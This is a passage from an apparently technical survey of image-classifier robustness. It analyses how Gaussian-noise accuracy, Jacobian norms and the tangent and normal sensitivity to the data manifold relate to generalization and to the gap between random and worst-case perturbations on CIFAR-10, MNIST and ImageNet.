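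Later work complicates this picture without overturning it. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. The models' average performance on 15 synthetic corruptions, including Gaussian noise, had a correlation of 0.76 with their performance on real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The comparison did not adjust for how well each model did on clear daytime pictures, so some of the correlation is probably due to better models doing better everywhere. For individual corruptions, the correlation was 0.87 between simulated and real snow, but only 0.35 between simulated and real fog and 0.27 between brightening and night. Resembling a real condition is evidently not enough for a corruption to predict performance in it, and Gaussian noise resembles none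 of these conditions.

A second difficulty is that the model may already have trained on noisy images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that image collections scraped from the web contain noisy, blurred and compressed pictures. Models trained on them do well on ImageNet-C, a standard set of ImageNet photographs with 15 synthetic corruptions, and their scores cluster near the top. It is unclear whether these models generalize better or were trained on similar images. Li and colleagues built six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as replacing an image with a mosaic of other pictures. Among nine models trained on the same web collection, accuracy on these distortions had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common tests.

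Two studies suggest that noise robustness is fairly specific to the kind of corruption or shift tested. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), networks gained robustness from structured noise whose pattern came from one type of image corruption. The gain carried over only partly to other corruptions. It did so mostly among those that add noise or change brightness, and best between Gaussian noise and impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) reports that a group of image classifiers ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. This is weak evidence, because two of the three training methods had only one run each on ImageNet-C.

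### Claims that a noise score supports

A reported accuracy under Gaussian noise is good evidence for the following claims:

- The classifier will have about this accuracy on similar images with the same σ, resolution and clipping.
- It is less sensitive to pixel noise at that σ than a classifier with the same clean accuracy and a lower noise score. This probably extends to similar kinds of noise.
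- If its clean accuracy is also high, its combined response to small changes in all directions is modest at most test images. With an assumption about the shape of the decision boundary, one can also estimate the distance to it.

It is not evidence for these claims:

- The classifier copes with changes of pose, lighting, background or weather.
- It has learned the structure of the data, as opposed to having trained on noisy images.
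- It will keep its advantage over another classifier at a different σ.
- A further increase in the score would make it a better classifier.

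## Reading the Jacobian norm as a predictor of generalization

As σ goes to zero, the noise test reduces to measuring the Jacobian norm. The squared norm, ‖J‖², is the sum of the squared gains along all D directions, weighted equally. For CIFAR-10, only about 28 of these 3,072 directions are tangent to the data manifold. In large experiments the norm is still a good guide to accuracy, which is surprising because accuracy on new photographs depends only on the network's outputs on or very near the manifold.

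### The correlation

Novak and colleagues trained more than 335,000 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They randomly chose each network's width (1 to 65,536 neurons per layer), depth (2 to 65 layers), optimizer, learning rate, batch size, activation function and initial weight scale. They cropped the images to the central 24 × 24 pixels, so D is 1,728. If d is still about 28, 1.6% of isotropic noise is tangent to the data manifold.

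They then kept the 2,160 CIFAR-10 configurations that classified every training image correctly. For these networks, the generalization gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) equals the test error. The gap was larger in networks with a larger average Jacobian norm at the test images, and the same relation held on the other data sets they tried. This selection is essential because a network that gives the same probabilities for every image has a Jacobian norm of zero but is right only one time in ten.

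Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single setting:

- correct or random training labels
- with or without shifted and flipped copies of the training images
- ReLU units or HardSigmoid units, which level off at 0 and 1
- small batches or all 50,000 images in every training step

In each comparison, the setting with the smaller generalization gap also had the lower Jacobian norm. Random labels and shifted copies of the images plausibly affect how the network responds to changes along the data manifold. A network that fits random labels has to give different answers to similar images, and a small shift moves an image along the manifold and should leave the answer unchanged. The type of unit and the batch size have no such connection to the manifold.

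In their ellipse experiment, they trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and measured the Jacobian norm along ellipses in input space. The norm was roughly uniform along random ellipses, but on ellipses through three training images it dropped sharply near each image. Between the images, it was higher when the three digits belonged to different classes than when they shared one. The experiment doesn't separate tangent from normal directions, so the drop near the images could come from the tangent part of the norm, the normal part or both.

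Some of the drop in the Jacobian norm is also automatic, because a network that has fitted the training images is confident there, and its output probabilities barely change with the input where it is confident. But Novak and colleagues also counted how often units switched between their linear pieces along the same paths. This count does not depend on confidence, and it dropped near the training images too.

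### Scores or probabilities

Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian of the class probabilities, and they remark in a footnote that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well. Logits are a classifier's raw class scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities by making them positive and rescaling them to add up to 1.

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, found the opposite. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to test images, averaged the resulting change over the ten logits, and defined sensitivity as the variance of this average over images and noise draws. Among common convolutional architectures trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, log sensitivity had a correlation of 0.97 with log test loss. They then compared four measurements on larger convolutional networks with test accuracies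 of up to 87%. The table gives each measurement's correlation with the test loss.

| Measurement | On class probabilities | On logits |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Response to Gaussian noise | 0.38 | 0.65 |

The two papers probably disagree largely because they predict different quantities. Novak and colleagues predict a gap in accuracy, while Forouzesh and colleagues predict the cross-entropy loss, which grows without bound as the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Doubling all of a network's logits doubles its logit Jacobian and roughly doubles the loss on images it confidently gets wrong, but changes none of its answers. The logit response and the loss can therefore rise together simply because both grow with the scale of the logits.

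A small test by Forouzesh and colleagues supports this. For four-layer networks trained on part of MNIST, sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96 with test loss but −0.76 with classification error, so the more sensitive networks tended to make fewer mistakes. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. The correlation with classification error became 0.09, which makes sensitivity almost no help in choosing a network for its accuracy.

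Other evidence from convolutional networks is more favourable. In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) trained networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the training labels scrambled. As width grows, test error falls, rises to a peak where the network is just large enough to fit every training label, and then falls again. The spectral norm of the Jacobian (the largest output change per unit of input change in any direction), measured at the training images, also peaked at this width and fell afterwards. Transformers showed the same pattern.

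Recent papers still rely on the link between the Jacobian norm and generalization. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) cites Novak and colleagues as evidence of a strong correlation. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) gives more direct evidence, reporting that adding a penalty on one norm of the logit Jacobian to the training loss improved a network's accuracy and worst-case robustness on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Such a penalty shrinks both the tangent and the normal response, so it is unclear which reduction caused the improvement.

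### Raising the norm without changing a prediction

Suppose that all images, both training and test images, lie exactly in a flat d-dimensional subspace through the origin, and let n be a unit vector perpendicular to it. Then nᵀx = 0 for every image x. Take any network with a single output f and gradient g, and define

f̃(x) = f(x) + λnᵀx

The two functions agree on every image, so they have the same training and test error. But the gradient of f̃ is g + λn, whose squared length is

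‖Pg‖² + ‖(I − P)g + λn‖²

The Jacobian norm grows without limit as λ grows. Conversely, the function f(Px), which first projects the input onto the subspace, makes the same predictions on the data but has no normal gradient.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) uses this construction to disguise what a classifier relies on. In its example, a bank scores loan applicants by gender, income and tax, with weights 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Tax is always 40% of income, so 0.4 × income − tax is zero for everyone. Adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score changes no decision, but it raises the length of the gradient from about 0.9 to about 1,077.

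With several classes, adding λnᵀx to a single logit raises the Jacobian norms of both the logits and the probabilities. Adding it to every logit raises only the Jacobian norm of the logits, because softmax gives the same output when the same value is added to all its inputs. The logits can therefore have a large Jacobian norm because of a term that doesn't change the class probabilities for any input, including noisy images.

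The construction also works when the data manifold is curved. Anders and colleagues prove that any smooth function on such a manifold extends smoothly to the whole input space, with whatever normal derivatives one chooses. To show that real networks can do this approximately, they trained copies of image classifiers to reproduce the original outputs while matching an arbitrary target for the gradient. The copies also gave almost the same outputs as the originals on test images.

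Any spread of the data off the subspace limits how large λ can be before the network's answers change. If real images stray from the subspace by about 0.003 along n, a λ of 30 changes a typical score by about 0.09, which would alter few answers. The two-layer network analysed earlier had a normal gradient of about 0.7, so the Jacobian norm could still grow about fortyfold.

Ordinary training is not designed to produce such functions, but it does not rule them out. Frozen initial weights and offsets between clusters both leave a response of this kind in the normal directions, and Haldar and colleagues' networks stayed about 99% accurate while that response did more damage. The geometry alone does not produce a correlation between the norm and the test error, so any correlation must come from the networks that people train.

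### What generalization bounds require

Mathematical bounds on the generalization gap might seem to settle the matter. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, derived one from the Jacobian. It rests on the margin γ, the distance that one can move from any training image without changing the predicted class. The margin is at least

γ ≥ o / max ‖J‖₂

where ‖J‖₂ is the spectral norm, the maximum runs over the region between data points, and o is proportional to the lead of the correct class over its closest rival at the output.

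The next step is to cover the manifold with balls of radius γ/2. Two points in the same ball are at most γ apart, so the classifier gives every image in a ball the same answer as a training image there. Suppose that (B/ρ)^d balls of radius ρ are enough to cover the manifold, where B is a constant that describes its size. With K classes and N training images, the gap is then, with probability at least 1 − p, at most

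√( ln 2 · K · 2^(d+1) · (B/γ)^d / N ) + √( 2 ln(1/p) / N )

The ambient dimension D does not appear, and the intrinsic dimension d is an exponent. Halving the margin multiplies the first term by 2^(d/2), which is 16,384 for d = 28.

The bound is too loose to predict anything for CIFAR-10. With N = 50,000, K = 10 and d = 28, the first term is below 1 only if γ is at least 1.5B, although a single ball of radius B covers the whole manifold. With d = 9, γ would still have to exceed 0.8B. Replacing the spectral norm with the larger Frobenius norm of Novak and colleagues loosens the bound further. For ten class probabilities, the Frobenius norm can be up to three times the spectral norm, which at d = 28 could increase the first term by a factor of up to 3^14, or about 4.8 million.

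The proof also does not need the normal part of the Jacobian, because its margin concerns only other data points. If the data lie in a flat subspace, the line between two images is tangent to it, so the argument works with the smaller ‖JP‖₂ in place of ‖J‖₂. Increasing λ in the construction above makes the original bound arbitrarily weak without changing the ‖JP‖₂ bound or the actual gap. A low full norm is thus sufficient for a large margin, but a high one need not reduce the margin.

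*Neural Expansion* (2026) gives a lower bound on generalization from a point along a direction v. The bound is inversely proportional to the size of Jv, so only the gain along v matters. Normal directions do matter when the test images carry worst-case perturbations, the case *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) covers.

### Is the norm mostly tangent after all?

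The puzzle would disappear if α were close to 1, because the norm would then measure sensitivity along the manifold. In 1,728 dimensions with d = 28, α exceeds one half only if the squared gain is more than 61 times as large along tangent directions as along normal ones.

Bordt and colleagues measured α in a favourable case. They used a generative network to produce 32 × 32 digits that lie exactly on a 10-dimensional manifold, and trained a convolutional classifier on them to over 99% test accuracy. The tangent part of the classifier's gradient had on average 0.31 of the gradient's length, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Squaring these gives an α of about 10% and a noise share of 1%. The average squared gain per direction was therefore about 11 times higher along the manifold than normal to it, but about 90% of the squared gradient was still normal.

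On CIFAR-10 the tangent part was smaller relative to chance. The average length ratio was 0.27, or an α of about 7%, in a sample of gradients that Bordt and colleagues showed to people in a user study. They used 144 tangent directions out of 3,072, so a random vector would have an α of about 4.7%. Worst-case training on the digits raised the ratio to 0.68, which is still an α of only 46%.

The tangent share also started at chance level, rose quickly in the first steps of training, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. The networks of Novak and colleagues had fitted every training label, so they were probably well into the decline. Bordt and colleagues also prove that accuracy does not determine α, by constructing a classifier with zero test error whose gradient is exactly tangent at almost half of the images and exactly normal at almost half. A dominant tangent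 part is therefore unlikely to explain the correlation.

### Causes that raise both parts

A small α need not prevent the norm from predicting test error. Write J_T for the tangent part, as before. Since ‖J_T‖² = α‖J‖²,

log ‖J‖ = log ‖J_T‖ − ½ log α

Suppose that ‖J_T‖ differs by a factor of 100 across a set of networks while α ranges from 2% to 10%. The variation in α changes the Jacobian norm by at most a factor of √5, or about 2.2, so the norm ranks the networks almost the same way as ‖J_T‖. The norm can therefore be a useful guide to ‖J_T‖ even when α is tiny, as long as α is similar across the networks.

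Many settings should change the tangential and normal parts of the Jacobian together. Multiplying the weights of every layer of an L-layer ReLU network by c multiplies the whole Jacobian by c^L. Novak and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the initial weights by a factor of 16. A network that starts with large random weights keeps much of that randomness after training, both along the manifold and off it.

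The results of Forouzesh and colleagues are good evidence for such a shared cause, partly because they defined sensitivity as the response of the average of the ten logits. A change in this average adds the same amount to every logit, so by itself it cannot change any class probability. Yet the measured response had a correlation of 0.97 with the test loss. Something must raise both, and the overall scale of the weights is the obvious candidate.

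Sensitivity measured before training also predicted the loss after training, when all networks started from standard normal weights and used no regularization. Before training, α is only d/D on average. For a fully connected network with M hidden layers of H units and K outputs, the calculation by Forouzesh and colleagues gives a sensitivity of

(D/K) · (H/2)^M · σ²

which depends on D but not on d. Their theoretical argument for the link to the loss treats trained weights as random too. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = J(x)x, so if its weights are random, it amplifies an image about as much as it amplifies noise. The noise response then shows how much the output would vary between training runs, and this variation accounts for most of the test loss when the training loss is near zero. The argument works only because it ignores the difference between tangent and normal directions.

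Gamba and colleagues found that the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices also peaked near the width where test error peaked. This product is computed from the weights alone and is an upper limit on the network's sensitivity anywhere in the input space. Many parts of ordinary training seem to control the Jacobian norm at the same time. *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) uses the average squared logit Jacobian norm as a measure of complexity and describes how many common training heuristics keep it low. *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for noise in the inputs, noise in the labels and the optimizer itself.

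If a shared cause is responsible, the norm should stop predicting test error in any comparison where α varies a lot. This happened in the robust training experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, where the response in normal directions fell first and the least sensitive networks were less accurate.

Jacobian norms can't be compared across image resolutions. In the earlier example of CIFAR-10 images enlarged by copying pixels, the norm halves although the predictions stay the same. Rescaling pixel values also changes the norm. Novak and colleagues normalized all inputs to unit variance, so their norms are not comparable with norms for pixels between 0 and 1.

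### Confidence

The norm of the class probabilities also depends on how confident the network is. Let p be the probability of the correct class among n classes, and suppose that the other classes share the rest equally. Novak and colleagues assume that all logit gradients have about the same length, G, and derive

‖J‖ ≈ G (1 − p) √(n²p² + n − 2) / (n − 1)

With ten classes this is 0.32G at p = 0.5, 0.10G at p = 0.9 and 0.011G at p = 0.99. The norm falls by a factor of 28 between 50% and 99% confidence, with no change in the logit gradients. Networks tend to be unsure about the images they get wrong, so the average coefficient of G might predict test error even if G were constant.

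The results for individual images fit the formula. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. Forouzesh and colleagues object to the probability norm because it makes a confidently wrong network look insensitive. The norm also depends on calibration. Doubling all the logits of a trained network changes none of its answers, but at an image with p = 0.99 it lowers the norm by a factor of between about 50 and 440, depending on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

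Confidence cannot be the whole explanation, since Gamba and colleagues found the peak in the Jacobian of the logits, before any softmax. But confidence may well explain why Novak and colleagues found that the probability norm predicted accuracy better than the logit norm. One could check this by computing the confidence factor alone, with the top probability in place of p, and comparing how well it and the full norm correlate with the generalization gap. Computing this factor requires no gradients or labels.

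### An experiment to separate the explanations

The decisive experiment would train many networks with varied settings, as Novak and colleagues did, and record the tangent norm, the normal norm and the average confidence for each. The explanations predict different results:

- If sensitivity along the manifold drives the correlation, the tangent norm should predict test error better than the full norm, and the normal norm should add nothing once the tangent norm is known.
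- If the scale of the weights drives it, both norms should predict about equally well. Both should become much weaker predictors among networks with the same width, initialization and optimizer.
- If confidence drives it, neither norm should add much once one controls for the average confidence.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Stutz and colleagues ran the closest one, using worst-case perturbations instead of Jacobian norms. They trained networks of a fixed design on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training set size. They then attacked each network with perturbations that could change any pixel by up to 0.3, and separately with perturbations that could only move along the manifold, for example by rotating or slanting a letter. More training images lowered the test error and the success rate of the attack along the manifold, but barely changed the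 success rate of the unrestricted attack, whose perturbations were almost entirely normal to the manifold.

The relation between tangent sensitivity and test error was clear for the letters with a known manifold and for handwritten characters. It was weaker for clothing images, where a generative network could only approximate the manifold. Training on perturbations along the manifold also reduced test error, especially when there were few training images. These results suggest that test error depends on tangent sensitivity and hardly at all on normal sensitivity.

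That seems to contradict Novak and colleagues, whose measurement mostly captured normal directions and did predict the generalization gap, but the two studies varied different things. Stutz and colleagues changed only the amount of training data. More data gives a network more information about the manifold without changing its design or initialization. Novak and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the design, initialization and optimizer, which can raise or lower both the tangent and normal parts of the Jacobian at once. On this reading, the norm is useful for choosing between networks that differ in such settings, and much less useful for judging whether a given network has seen enough data.

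## Reading the gap between random and worst-case perturbations

A CIFAR-10 classifier often gives the same answer after Gaussian noise moves an image by a distance of 5.5, yet a well-chosen change only 0.3 long can be enough to alter that answer. The size of this gap does not depend on the manifold's dimension d, and the worst-case perturbations of ordinary networks are mostly normal to the manifold. The gap therefore does not arise because noise leaves the manifold in directions that supposedly don't affect the classifier, while the worst-case perturbation moves along the manifold towards another category.

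### Where the factor of √D comes from

A small perturbation δ changes a single output with gradient g by gᵀδ. Among all perturbations of length ℓ, the one that points along g causes the largest change, ℓ‖g‖. A random perturbation of the same length has an average squared component of ℓ²/D along any given direction, including the direction of g. Its typical (root-mean-square) effect is therefore ℓ‖g‖/√D, and the worst case is stronger by a factor of

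ℓ‖g‖ / (ℓ‖g‖/√D) = √D

The factor is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet photographs with D = 150,528. It is the same whether g is tangent to the manifold, normal to it or in between. Random noise has little effect on the output because it spreads its length over all D directions, and only one of them affects the output.

Restricting the noise to tangent directions would close only part of the gap. Tangent noise of length ℓ spreads over d directions and typically changes the output by ℓ‖Pg‖/√d, which is √(αD/d) times the effect of isotropic noise. With d = 28 and α = 10%, this factor is 3.3, and the worst-case perturbation would still change the output about 17 times as much as tangent noise. If α equals d/D, tangent noise is no more effective than isotropic noise.

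If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance ℓ from an image, a random line through the image meets it at distance ℓ√D/|z|, where D is the input dimension and z is approximately a standard Gaussian variable. For CIFAR-10, the median distance is about 82ℓ. One line in twenty reaches the boundary within 28ℓ, and one in twenty travels more than 880ℓ. The average is infinite for a perfectly flat boundary because z can be arbitrarily close to zero, so papers should report the median distance along random directions.

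These distances can be too long to be informative. With ℓ = 0.3 the median distance is about 25, while two CIFAR-10 images picked at random are about 20 apart. Noise of that length has σ ≈ 0.45 and nearly hides the picture, so a changed label is no longer clearly a mistake.

### Several outputs

With several outputs, the worst-case change is ℓ‖J‖₂, where ‖J‖₂ is the spectral norm, and the typical random change is ℓ‖J‖/√D. Their ratio is

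√D · ‖J‖₂ / ‖J‖ = √(D/r), with r = ‖J‖² / ‖J‖₂²

The number r is the stable rank of the Jacobian, which is roughly the number of perpendicular input directions whose gain is close to the largest. It is 1 if a single direction causes the whole response, and it is at most the number of outputs. For the ten class scores of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the gap is therefore a factor of 17.5 to 55. A switch from one particular class to another depends only on the difference between their two scores, which is a single output, so the factor is again √D.

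According to *Neural Expansion*, the stable rank stays low even for hidden layers, which can have hundreds of outputs. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the Jacobian from the image to the last hidden layer typically has only 10 to 15 singular values clearly above zero. (The singular values are the gains along a particular set of perpendicular input directions.) If 15 of them were equal and the rest zero, r would be 15 and the gap about 14. Unequal values would make r smaller and the gap larger. The appendix that the paper cites for this spectrum covers only MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 figure is less certain.

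In the MNIST experiments, training concentrated the network's sensitivity in a few directions. After one epoch, an image could move about equally far along every singular direction before its predicted label changed. After 50 epochs, it could move less far along the few sensitive directions and much farther along the others, and the average distance had risen by about 60%. The paper links the long distances to the data manifold, but few of the insensitive directions can be tangent to it, because if the manifold's dimension d is about 13, at least 771 of the 784 directions are normal.

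### Worst cases within a random subspace

Fawzi and colleagues studied a mixture of random and worst-case noise by picking a random m-dimensional subspace and searching inside it for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. When m = 1, the search covers a single random direction, and when m = D, it covers the whole input space, which is the ordinary worst case. They proved that the shortest perturbation in the subspace is about √(D/m) times as long as the worst-case one.

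For a linear classifier with two classes, the proof is short. Let w be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors and s the difference between their scores at the image. The nearest point of the boundary is at distance s/‖w‖. A perturbation confined to a random m-dimensional subspace S changes the score difference only through the projection of w onto S, so the distance within S is s/‖P_S w‖, where P_S projects onto S. This is ‖w‖/‖P_S w‖ times the unrestricted distance. The inverse square of that ratio is the share of w's squared length inside S, which averages m/D for the same reason that the tangent share of the noise averages d/D.

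The tail bound on projections then limits how far the ratio can deviate from √(D/m). For a linear classifier with ten classes and m = 250, their Theorem 1 puts the ratio between 15% below and 22% above this value, with probability at least 97.8%. For a single random direction, the guaranteed range is very wide, as expected from the spread of 1/|z|.

In CIFAR-10, a random subspace with D/100, or about 31, dimensions is about 99% normal to the manifold. Yet by this law it contains a label-changing perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one in the full input space. A subspace that is almost entirely normal to the manifold therefore offers little protection once someone can choose the perturbation within it. One demonstration restricted the perturbations of a photograph to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes. This subspace is not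 random and has 228 times fewer dimensions than the input, but it still contained a label-changing perturbation too faint to see.

They tested the law on 1,000 images for each of four networks. The table shows the results for m = D/100, the smallest subspaces in the experiment. A value of 1 in the third column means exact agreement with √(D/m). The last column gives the scatter that a flat boundary between two classes would produce, because random subspaces vary in how much of w they contain.

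| Network | m | Measured length relative to the law | Standard deviation between images | Expected for a flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST | 8 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| LeNet on CIFAR-10 | 31 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| VGG-F on ImageNet | 1,505 | 1.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| VGG-19 on ImageNet | 1,505 | 1.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The averages agree with the law to within 10%. On MNIST the scatter is close to what a flat boundary would produce. The extra scatter in the other three networks probably comes from curved boundaries and from searches that did not find the shortest perturbation.

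### How flat the boundary has to be

Deep networks have curved boundaries, so Fawzi and colleagues also proved a version of the law with a condition on the curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. The curvature κ is the inverse of the smallest such radius. For a worst-case length ℓ, the condition is

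κℓ ≤ (0.2/ζ) · m/D

where ζ is a constant, at least 1, that approaches 1 as m grows.

A random perturbation must have length about ℓ√D to reach a flat boundary at distance ℓ, because it runs nearly parallel to the boundary. Over that length, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about (ℓ√D)²/(2R) = Dℓ²/(2R), which must be small compared with ℓ for the flat estimate to hold. With m = 1 and ζ = 1, the curvature condition requires R to be at least 5Dℓ, which keeps the bend to at most about ℓ/10.

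For CIFAR-10 and ℓ = 0.3, this condition requires R to be at least 4,600, although the space of valid images is only 55 across from corner to corner. With m = D/100, the required radius is still at least 500ℓ, or 150. The theorem also assumes a smooth boundary, but a ReLU network's boundary has kinks, where no ball of positive radius fits on one of the two sides. Strictly, the condition therefore fails for such networks. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the evidence that the law holds in practice is the experiment in the table.

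Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through an image, each spanned by the worst-case direction and a random direction. They did not compute κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The boundaries in the slices looked nearly straight except at junctions where three classes meet. These junctions do not affect the condition, because it applies to each pair of classes separately.

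### Worst cases confined to the manifold

The tangent space is also a subspace, with d dimensions, but it is not a random one. A trained network's gradient may favour it or avoid it. The share of the squared gradient inside it is α by definition, so for a locally flat boundary

shortest tangent perturbation = ℓ/√α, shortest normal perturbation = ℓ/√(1 − α)

Here g is the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores. If the gradient's direction were unrelated to the manifold, α would be d/D and the tangent perturbation would be √(D/d) times as long as the unrestricted one, or 10.5 times for CIFAR-10 with d = 28. A larger ratio means the network is less sensitive along the manifold than chance would predict, and a smaller ratio means it is more sensitive.

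The measurements for checking these formulas come from Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They estimated the tangent space at each image with an autoencoder and searched for unrestricted, tangent-only and normal-only perturbations that change the label. The unrestricted perturbations had average lengths of 1.01 for MNIST, 0.30 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet.

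They also projected the unrestricted perturbation onto the tangent space and reported the ratio of its full length to the length of its tangent part. If the unrestricted perturbation points along the gradient, this ratio is 1/√α, so it can be used to estimate α and predict the results of the restricted searches. The last four columns give lengths as multiples of the unrestricted length.

| Images | d/D | Estimated α | Tangent only: predicted | Tangent only: measured | Normal only: predicted | Normal only: measured |
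|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.0% | 7.4% | 3.7 | 3.6 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 5.6 | 6.2 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet | 2.4% | 3.3% | 5.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The predictions are within about 10% of the measurements. In a further check using the class scores, the tangent part of the unrestricted perturbation caused 8%, 4% and 2% of the total change in the three data sets. A linear network would give α, which is 7.4%, 3.2% and 3.3%. The networks behave almost linearly at these short distances.

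In the table, a CIFAR-10 image has to move six times as far when it must stay on the manifold, but a randomly oriented gradient would already give a factor of 4.9. On MNIST and ImageNet, the tangent perturbations were shorter than chance would predict, which is a factor of 7.0 on MNIST and 6.5 on ImageNet. Converted to average squared gain per direction, α gives a tangent gain 3.8 times the normal gain on MNIST, 0.8 times on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 times on ImageNet.

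The estimates of the tangent space are rough. Shamir and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, and gave it 128 dimensions, which may be too many. They also computed the tangent directions at the autoencoder's reconstruction of the image instead of at the image itself. The paper gives the average distance between the image and its reconstruction as 7.9, but the mean squared error it reports implies about 0.55 if that error is per pixel. Even the smaller figure exceeds the worst-case perturbation's length of 0.30. The close agreement in the table shows that the formulas work for the 128 directions the autoencoder supplied, but it doesn't show that those directions are tangent to the manifold of photographs.

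### Finding the boundary from noise errors

The factor of √D also works in reverse, so errors under random noise can show how close the boundary is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, did this with a locally flat boundary at distance ℓ from an image. Noise pushes the image across when its component towards the boundary exceeds ℓ. That component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the error rate μ over many noisy copies of the image satisfies

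μ = Φ(−ℓ/σ), or ℓ = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 gives ℓ = 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23. In three dimensions, this noise would be about 0.17 long, shorter than the distance to the boundary. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions it is 5.5 long, 24 times the distance. The estimate of ℓ is the same in both cases.

The formula needs only a modest number of noisy copies. With 1,000 copies at σ = 0.1 and a true error rate of 1%, sampling error moves the estimate of ℓ only between about 0.22 and 0.25. Even if none of the 1,000 copies changes the answer, the true error rate could still be 0.3%, which would put the boundary just 0.27 away.

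One has to apply the formula to each image separately. A 20% test-set error rate under noise could mean that each image fails on a fifth of the draws, which would put every boundary 0.08 away at σ = 0.1. It could also mean that a fifth of the images always fail, which would reveal nothing about how far the others are from the boundary.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ that gave a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient-based search could find. Most points lay close to the line ℓ = 2.33σ. The network trained on worst-case perturbations deviated most, and its boundaries were farther away than the formula predicted from its errors under noise. Worst-case training mainly increased the distance to the nearest error, whereas training on noise mainly raised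 the σ at which the error rate reached 1%.

The formula estimates the distance to the class that the noise errors fall into, and another class may be much closer. For example, at σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", which puts the poodle boundary about 0.25 away. A search for that label found it at 0.19, but a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

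Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to give a bound that holds for any boundary shape. If a fraction μ (below one half) of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary attains this bound exactly, so for a given noise error rate no other shape keeps the typical noisy copy farther from an error. The five networks they tested were close to the bound. It applies to noisy images, which are almost all far off the manifold, and does not limit the distance from a clean photograph to the nearest error.

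### Why short random perturbations find so little

Random testing is unlikely to find an error if the noise is only a few times longer than the worst-case perturbation. If a flat decision boundary lies at distance ℓ from the input, a random perturbation of length kℓ crosses it with probability about Φ(−√D/k), where D is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 (D = 3072), this is 16% at k = 55, 1% at k = 24 and about one in 70 million at k = 10.

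Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, ran such tests with networks that separate two categories at a time. For every image with a known label-changing perturbation, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to k times as long. At least one draw changed the label for 0.17% of these images in the CIFAR-10 test set at k = 2, 2.6% at k = 5 and 41% at k = 10. For a pretrained ResNet50 on ImageNet, the figure was only 2.5% at k = 10.

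These percentages are low, but much higher than a flat boundary would allow. If the boundary were flat, fewer than one CIFAR-10 image in 10,000 should have failed with 2,000 draws at k = 10, but 41% did. The most likely reason is that the known perturbations were not the shortest ones, since Sutton and colleagues looked along a single gradient-based direction for each image. If the true distance to a flat boundary were below about 60% of the known length, at least one of the 2,000 draws would probably have crossed it. Boundaries that bend towards the image would also raise the failure rate.

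Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to find worst-case errors, because the number of draws needed grows exponentially with D when the noise length is a fixed multiple of ℓ. This does not contradict Ford and colleagues, who fix σ, so their noise length grows with √D. At σ = 0.1 the noise is long enough to cause errors at a measurable rate, which the formula converts into a distance.

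The two papers do report conflicting results on training with noise. Ford and colleagues found that it moved the boundary farther away. Sutton and colleagues found that even large noise barely reduced vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy. Ford and colleagues drew σ for each image at random between zero and a maximum, so their networks also trained on nearly clean images, which may explain part of the difference.

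### Explanations that place worst cases off the manifold

The factor of √D is the ratio between random and worst-case lengths, but it does not account for why the worst-case length is as small as 0.3 or for the direction of the worst-case perturbation. Several theories address these questions.

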